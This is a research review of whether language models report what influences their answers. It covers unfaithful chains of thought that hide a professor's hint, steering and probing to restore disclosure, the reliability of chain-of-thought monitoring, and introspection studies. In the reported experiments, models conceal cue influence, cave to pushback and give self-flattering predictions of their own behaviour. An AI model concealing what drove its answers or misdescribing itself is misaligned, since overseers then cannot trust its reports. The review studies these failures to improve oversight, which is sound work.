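Where steering worked, how the vector was built made little difference. On GPQA, a vector built from one cue raised mentions of another about as much as one built for that cue. On MMLU, all four construction methods raised Gemma-3 12B's mentions by 24 to 28 points, including the one whose target passage named no particular cue. The vector therefore did not need to be built from an admission about professors. But the passage that named no cue was about considering the hints in the problem, which is close to Mehta's instruction to check for hints, and that instruction made models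 report hints that were not there.

It is also unclear how specific the effect is to disclosure. In a comparison on GPQA, the vector built from the fixed passage was almost at right angles to the one built from the model's own responses, yet the two had similar effects. Tripling the steering strength from 2.5 to 7.5 also made little difference. On MMLU this could be because mentions were already near their maximum, but on GPQA they were well below it. Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiments did not include a random vector of the same strength, which would have shown how much any disturbance at that layer changes the reasoning. However, 29% of responses on MMLU gained a mention and only 3% lost one, so random disturbance is not the most likely explanation.

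### Mentions with and without cue use

GPT-5 nano judged only whether a response showed awareness of the cue, so "A professor favours C, but the answer is B" would count. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check these judgements against those of human readers or a second model. This could matter a great deal for the professor cue, on which Young's two counting methods differed by more than 40 points.

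The vector seems to have made the model mention the professor more often regardless of its answer, so the extra mentions may not have tracked the professor's influence. Among MMLU responses that chose the professor's option, mentions rose from 69% to 95%. A rough calculation from the overall rates suggests that mentions in the remaining responses rose from about 59% to about 86%, which is almost the same gain.

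On GPQA, the same calculation shows mentions of the cue rising from 61% to 63% among responses that chose the professor's option and from about 43% to 60% among the rest. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that most of the gain came from responses that had not used the cue. These mentions may be truthful, since a model can notice the professor's answer and disagree with it. But they are not evidence that steering made the model reveal what had changed its answer.

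Cue use is also uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues inferred it from the chosen option and did not compare each answer with one given without the cue. They point out that the cued option accounted for 76% to 87% of wrong answers, far more than chance would produce. This supports the measure on average, but less on hard questions. Without a cue, Gemma-3 12B answers 81% of MMLU questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would choose any particular wrong option about 6% of the time, which is a fifth of the measured cue use. On GPQA it answers 34% correctly, so the same calculation gives 22%, a third of the measured cue use with the professor cue.

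Nguyen and colleagues used probes only to choose the layer to steer. Each probe had more weights than training examples and separated those examples perfectly, which is a sign of overfitting. They then picked the layer whose probe did best on the test questions, so even the test scores overstate how well the probes work. On GPQA, the chosen probes ranked a response that mentioned the cue above one that didn't 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The procedure selected layer 10 for MMLU and layer 15 for GPQA with the professor, so some of the difference between the results may come from the layer. Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7 points.

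Other work also shows that whether a model mentions a cue can be only weakly related to whether the cue influences it. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B discussed a hint in about two thirds of its responses when it reasoned at length. In 60% of all responses, it discussed the hint even though a probe detected no reliance on it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with another kind of disclosure, in which a model states that it is being tested. Steering made these statements more frequent in Qwen3-8B and two Olmo3 models. At the most effective setting for Qwen3-8B, the average score implied that the model made some such statement on any given prompt. The statements were true because all the prompts came from a benchmark, but a model that treated every prompt as a test would have scored just as well.

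A better test of steering would compare questions where the professor changed the model's answer with questions where the model agreed with the professor anyway. It would count as disclosure only statements that the professor influenced the answer.

### Recovering silent responses

Nguyen and colleagues extended an earlier result that seems stronger. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports that steering recovered up to 46% of monitorability in models trained to reason, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from text the model had not written worked about as well as vectors built from its own responses.

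The 46% is a share of responses that were unfaithful before steering, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report the change in mentions as a share of all responses. If a fifth of all responses didn't mention the cue before steering, getting 46% of those to mention it would raise the overall rate of mentions by only about 9 percentage points. Occhipinti and colleagues separately count the responses that became worse, as collateral effects.

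Gemma-3 12B's results with the professor on GPQA show how much this choice matters. Steering added a mention to 22% of all responses and removed one from 16%. Since 45% of responses had no mention before steering, the recovery rate would be 22 out of 45, or 49%. That is higher than Occhipinti and colleagues' best figure, although the overall mention rate rose by only 6 points. Any disturbance that makes a model rewrite its reasoning will add mentions to some responses and remove them from others, and a recovery rate counts only the additions. Occhipinti and colleagues' claim therefore depends on the low collateral effects, which make it unlikely that the recovery came from undirected rewriting.

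Steering can also reduce disclosure, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) showed with Qwen3-8B in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They found that adding a system prompt restored disclosure.

### What a probe can read and what a report can use

Even if a probe can read a fact from a model's activations, the model may not have been able to report it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows one problem with inferring that it could. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 first analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers then fed the analyses back into the model and trained probes to detect whether each one contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability or tracing the flow of data.

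The probes ranked an analysis with the step above one without it 84% to 98% of the time, but classifiers based only on which words occurred in the same stretch of text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no greater on the model's own analyses than on analyses by a larger model. The probes may therefore have detected only the text that the model was reading.

This result shows that probes for a cue's influence need to be compared with a classifier trained on the text alone. It does not show that such probes are equally uninformative, because the probes tested here were used to detect steps stated in an analysis. Mirtaheri and Belkin made only a weaker comparison, with GPT-5 nano reading the reasoning.

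Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations that is absent from the text, the model may be unable to report it, because it may never combine its activations the way the probe does. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) therefore describe what their probes find only as "linearly decodable" and treat steering as separate, weak evidence of causation.

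Li, Ma and colleagues also tested causation by replacing the activations' component along one probe's direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the probe's direction had somewhat more effect, but much of the change could have come from any disturbance to the model.

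In a second experiment, they looked for where in the network a professor's opinion affects the answer. They used questions that the same model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it and measured how far the model's preference returned to the correct answer. In seven such tests, they found no compact site that selectively controlled the professor's effect. Of the chains of thought they examined, 73% mentioned the professor, but with a sample of only 30, they could not determine whether these mentions were related to the effect of copying activations. The influence may be spread widely across the network, or the tests may have missed its location. If it is spread out, it could be harder for a model to report than a single, well-defined signal.

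Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained probes to detect whether a hint influenced a model's answer. They fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to rely on hints that gave the correct answer, and counted the model as relying on a hint only when the hint changed its answer. A probe could not succeed just by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because the model often reached the right answer without the hint.

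Probes on the activations at the answer were the most consistently accurate method, even in models that replace written reasoning with internal states that people can't read directly. Monitors that read the written reasoning could be just as accurate in mathematics, because the written steps often led to a different number from the hinted answer. The written reasoning was less revealing in common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same option.

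But the hints were always correct, so they could change an answer only on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. A probe that detected whether the model could solve a question unaided would therefore have predicted most cases of reliance on the hint. A model with access to that signal could make a good guess about the hint's influence, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test whether these models could use the signal to report that influence. They had trained the models to write bare equations, a few supporting facts or only an answer.

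## Training reports of influences that the prompt does not show

In nearly every experiment so far, the influence the model had to report was in text it could read, so other readers of that text could also make a fair guess at it.

If experimenters fine-tune a model until it favours homes with low ceilings, the preference is stored in the model's weights and affects its choices without appearing in any prompt. Someone who compares the descriptions of two homes can see their ceiling heights and floor areas, but not how much each affects the model's choice.

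### A hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instilled such preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, and the experimenters drew a weight between −100 and 100 at random for each attribute. The character prefers whichever option has the higher score:

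score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is an attribute's weight and x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to make different units comparable. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first has values of 0.5 for light and 0.9 for height, so it scores 40 − 54 = −14. The second has values of 0.3 and 0.2, so it scores 24 − 12 = 12, and Macbeth chooses it even though it is darker and has a lower ceiling. Common sense would suggest the opposite choice, and the experimenters drew the weights at random so that common sense would not be a reliable guide to Macbeth's preferences.

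Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in total. These examples showed the options and the preferred one, but never the weights. To estimate the weights each model was using, they had it make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted those choices.

To collect reports, they opened new conversations, showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model had to leave out its decision, so it could not infer its preferences from its choices. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.

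Finally, they trained the models to report the instilled weights. The training examples paired the same question with the weights of 50 characters, and the test used the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use and guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
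| Weights in use and reports, after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in use and reports, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that researchers have found when people report the weights behind their own choices is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether the report training improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. They had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, based on what the models had already learned about them. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

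### What the models could report beforehand

The correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 are the most important evidence for prior access, because at that stage the models had trained only on choices. The weights they reported already shared about 29% and 25% of their variation (the square of the correlation) with the weights they used. The later training cannot have supplied the information the reports lacked about the tested characters, because its examples gave the weights of other characters. So the models held information about their preferences, in a form their reports could draw on, before anyone trained them to report.

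The models may have known more about their weights before this training than the correlation of 0.54 suggests. They were asked how "heavily" they weighted each attribute, and a model might answer 70 for noise because noise mattered a lot, when the correct answer is −70 because noise counts against a home. If the weights are spread evenly over the range, a model that knew them all exactly but gave the size without the sign in 30% of cases would reach a correlation of only 0.72. A few examples of correct reports would teach the model to include the sign without telling it anything new about itself. Scoring the sizes and signs separately would show how much of the gain came from correcting signs in this way.

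Although the models had this access before the report training, they may have acquired it during the training on choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they acknowledge that instilling the weights may also have instilled a disposition to report them. A model that sees Macbeth pick dim condos 50 times may simply learn that Macbeth likes dim condos, then recall this fact about the character both to choose and to report. When a professor's remark changes a single answer, the model has no comparable fact from training to recall.

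The result for Jean Valjean and the other new characters avoids this problem, since no training had shaped those preferences. However, the weights behind them were not random. GPT-4o chooses Valjean's cereal according to its general picture of him, and another model with a similar picture might guess the weights about as well as GPT-4o reports them. Comparing GPT-4o's reports with another model's guesses would be the natural control. The new characters also came with the same question and answer format as the training examples, so the result shows transfer to new content within a familiar task.

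### Accurate reports that nobody trained

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied when models become able to report instilled preferences. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the choices of 100 characters with random preference weights, without including any reports in the training, and tested both choices and reports as training went on. At checkpoint 1,000, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

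Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports of the instilled preferences never became accurate. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with those preferences, which remains unexplained.

Atkinson and colleagues' fine-tuning put all its changes into an adapter spread over the largest model's 64 layers. To find out what had changed inside the model, they removed the adapter from every layer before a certain point, or from every layer after it, and varied that point. The removals took effect five to six layers earlier at checkpoint 3,000 than at checkpoint 1,000, so training had apparently shifted the preferences towards the start of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this matters because the model's existing machinery for putting information into words can use a preference only if an early enough layer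 supplies it.

They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which could not report its preferences after ordinary training. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, but were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with its choices when they trained only later layers. This is better evidence than the removals, because the experimenters controlled which layers could store the preferences and the accuracy of the reports changed as predicted.

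A model can therefore gain access to an influence through training, even when the training rewards only choices. At checkpoint 1,000 the model had most of the preferences it had at checkpoint 3,000, but it mostly failed to report them. By checkpoint 3,000 it reported them well without any practice at reporting, so someone who tested only that checkpoint might conclude that it could report its preferences as soon as it had them. GPT-4o's 0.54 could have arisen in the same way during its training on choices. The same caution applies to fine-tuning that raises disclosure of cues, since the training may move information to where the model can use it in its reports.

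The tests that the model failed at checkpoint 1,000, though, required an immediate answer. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same series of checkpoints reason in writing first, the reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout. The model may have imagined some choices and worked out its tastes from them. If so, it had the capacity, as defined here, to report its tastes before it could report them immediately. This was a single run, so the details may not replicate.

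The delay may also be specific to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma-4 models, reports either improved together with choices or stayed poor. Accurate reports again appeared only in the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters. The one accurate version that the researchers examined also stored its preferences early.

### Shared machinery

Training could make a model's reports accurate by coincidence, without connecting them to the process that makes its choices. To test for a connection, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one started from checkpoint 1,000 and the other from checkpoint 3,000. For each model, they estimated which of the newly added weights mattered most for choosing and which mattered most for reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were.

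The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In the accurate models, the weights that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were around layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the weights' importance for reporting still peaked at layer 38, but their importance for choosing peaked at layer 49. Activating only the weights that mattered for one task also restored performance on the other much more efficiently in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

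So in these models, an accurate report and the choice it describes tend to have a common source. But the scores overlap too much to certify any single model, and across 100 characters within one model, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20). A shared source could also simply mean that the model stores a fact about a character and uses it for both the choice and the report.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more clearly between the information in a model's activations and what the model reports. The experiment used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it read one of them, and asked it which one. At the checkpoint after 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe could identify the sentence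 from the activations 98.3% of the time, but the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

The early failure may mean only that a barely trained model could not follow the question. That explanation fits the finished model's results less well, because its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the disturbance entered at layer 6 instead of layer 0, although the question was the same. A probe did better than chance even in an untrained network, which has no ability to report.

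### Beating an outside model

A stricter test for private information compares the model with an outsider that has had the same training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) count a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the same training data does not. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned one model on thousands of facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts, then had both predict the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

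The questions were simple, such as whether the model's answer to a number puzzle would be even or odd, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, and GPT-4o predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. If only one model had shown this advantage, it might just have been better at the task. More data would not have helped GPT-4o predict Llama, since its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

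Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the test to hints. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions, chosen so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the answer would then be.

| What the models predicted | The model itself | Outside model with the same training |
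|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions sway Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Qwen3-8B's answer without the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The last two rows are closest to the disclosure of cues, and their results conflict. Binder and colleagues tested predictions of whether something like "Are you sure?" would make Llama switch its answer, and found that the outsider did at least as well as Llama itself. Li, Guo and colleagues found that the model did much better than the outsider. Training also made a great difference, since Qwen had previously predicted a change only 8.6% of the time and got the whole prediction right in 8.9% of cases.

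The choice of outsider may explain much of the disagreement. The definition requires the outsider to be the stronger model. GPT-4o is stronger than Llama 3.1 70B, but Llama 3.1 8B is not stronger than Qwen3-8B. An outsider that does poorly on the exam questions will also do poorly at predicting Qwen's answers.

Another possible explanation is what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract the "u". Qwen could similarly work out which letter it would choose without the hint and compare it with the hinted one. Self-simulation works best when the answer is very short, and Binder and colleagues found that models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review. Karvonen and colleagues did not restrict their tests to single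 letters, and they found no advantage when the same two small models predicted each other's behaviour after edits to a prompt.

If self-simulation is the explanation, Qwen's advantage over outsiders is that it can rerun its own computation without the hint. This is enough for it to disclose the hint's influence correctly, even with no record of that influence. But rerunning would be of little use for a long chain of thought that a professor's remark has influenced at many points.

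In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) raised a further objection to *Looking Inward*. A model may predict itself better than it predicts another model without any introspection, because the two differ in their training data and in how they tend to respond to a task, while its predictions about itself come from a nearly identical network. When Song and colleagues tested judgements about language, the similarity between models largely accounted for such advantages.

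Another experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues fits this objection. They trained several models to describe what kind of text activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A closely related model can therefore learn to describe these features as well as the model that contains them. According to later work summarised by Rubin and colleagues, models can pass some introspection tests by noticing that something is abnormal, and accurate reports may depend on information that merely correlates with the signal being reported.

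### Predicting tendencies instead of answers

Outsiders do even better at predicting how a model tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, misuse and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated how well its predictions ranked the subjects.

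Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. Across all twelve model set-ups and nine evaluations, models' predictions about themselves from a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour (0.28), as did the other models' average predictions about themselves (0.35). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates models predicted for themselves from a description were about 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general.

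Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of its own measured behaviour in some situations and asked it to predict its behaviour in the others. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. The models evidently got their useful information from the record and had no special skill in interpreting their own.

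Next, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, much as Binder and colleagues had done. On a measure of acquiescence, a tendency to agree, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how readily the models agreed, most of all in Llama, so the training examples described their old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a fine-tuned model may partly describe how it behaved before training. Their figures for Qwen2.5-72B fit this, since its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour (0.95 against 0.85). In their table, however, Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour (0.93 against 0.74).

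Binder and colleagues also found that a model's predictions about itself can change when its behaviour does. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. A change in behaviour therefore does not always make trained reports obsolete, but an experimenter has to measure the behaviour again to check whether it has.

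The gains were also limited to the format used in training. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on 30,000 questions about its response to individual prompts, which raised its accuracy on new questions of this kind from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its predictions of its general tendencies hardly changed (from 0.18 to 0.19). Training on rates improved some predictions of rates, but not the predictions models made after seeing the test questions. On an evaluation of demographic bias, three of the four models improved partly because training had made them more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. All four still showed a gain specific to the model once such changes were accounted for.

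Plunkett and colleagues' transfer to new characters is less of an exception than it seems, because the form of the question stayed the same. The facts being reported also differ in kind. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the activations that produce a model's response to one prompt already contain that response, so training only has to connect a report to it, whereas no single computation contains a rate over many situations. An observer can detect Macbeth's taste for dim condos only from many choices, but the model has to apply something like a weight in each one. The influence of a professor's remark is different again, because it is the difference between the model's answers with and without the remark, and the model gives only one of them.

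### Rules that models use and cannot state

The most direct evidence of a missing capacity comes from Emil Ryd's post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*. Ryd trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to solve four tasks at once, without written reasoning:

- sorting lists of four to eight numbers
- finding a colour with the help of two tables
- choosing the first move in chess puzzles
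- playing Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a board of 16 squares

After each answer, Ryd asked the model to justify it. For every task except chess, Ryd also asked the model to explain the task's rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the rules and judged the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. In Hot Square Capture, a piece can capture only when it moves from one of eight "hot" squares. The models' explanations gave invented rules instead, such as one about a hot square lying between two pieces. Explanations of the sorting task were often correct, though some described the order as alphabetical. Even the correct ones are weak evidence that the model has access to what influenced its answer, because the sorted list was already in its context and ascending order is the obvious guess.

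Ryd found a clear case of such guessing in a version of the table task. The model had to look up the numbers for two Greek letters, add them and find the colour for the sum, without being told to add. In the main version, the hidden step was to subtract the smaller number from the larger. After training on the addition version, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before training, when it had learned nothing about the task.

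In another experiment, the models could write out their reasoning while they learned Hot Square Capture through reinforcement learning. Both learned to play, but their reasoning was incoherent, and neither learned to state the rules. Gpt-oss-20b kept responding that it did not know them. Letting a model reason in writing therefore does not guarantee that it will state what it has learned.

Some of these failures don't show that a model lacked access to its own reasoning. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions with a best move, so a model could learn good moves for many of them without representing the rule about hot squares, and it would then have no rule to report. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to talk about chess at all. The subtraction task is a better test because Ryd drew new tables for every question, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Both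 models are fairly small, and larger ones might do better. When Atkinson and colleagues trained every layer, they found accurate reports only in models with about 30 billion parameters.

In a comment under the post, a reader suggests why models might report a preference but not a rule. A model may learn a tendency as the trait of a familiar type of person, such as someone who takes risks, and can then describe itself as that type. Subtracting the numbers of Greek letters is a trait of few familiar types of person, so the model learns the procedure as a pattern without a description. Deferring to professors is a familiar trait, so a model might well learn to describe itself that way. It would then be right about its general tendency but still unable to say which answers it had changed to defer to the professor.
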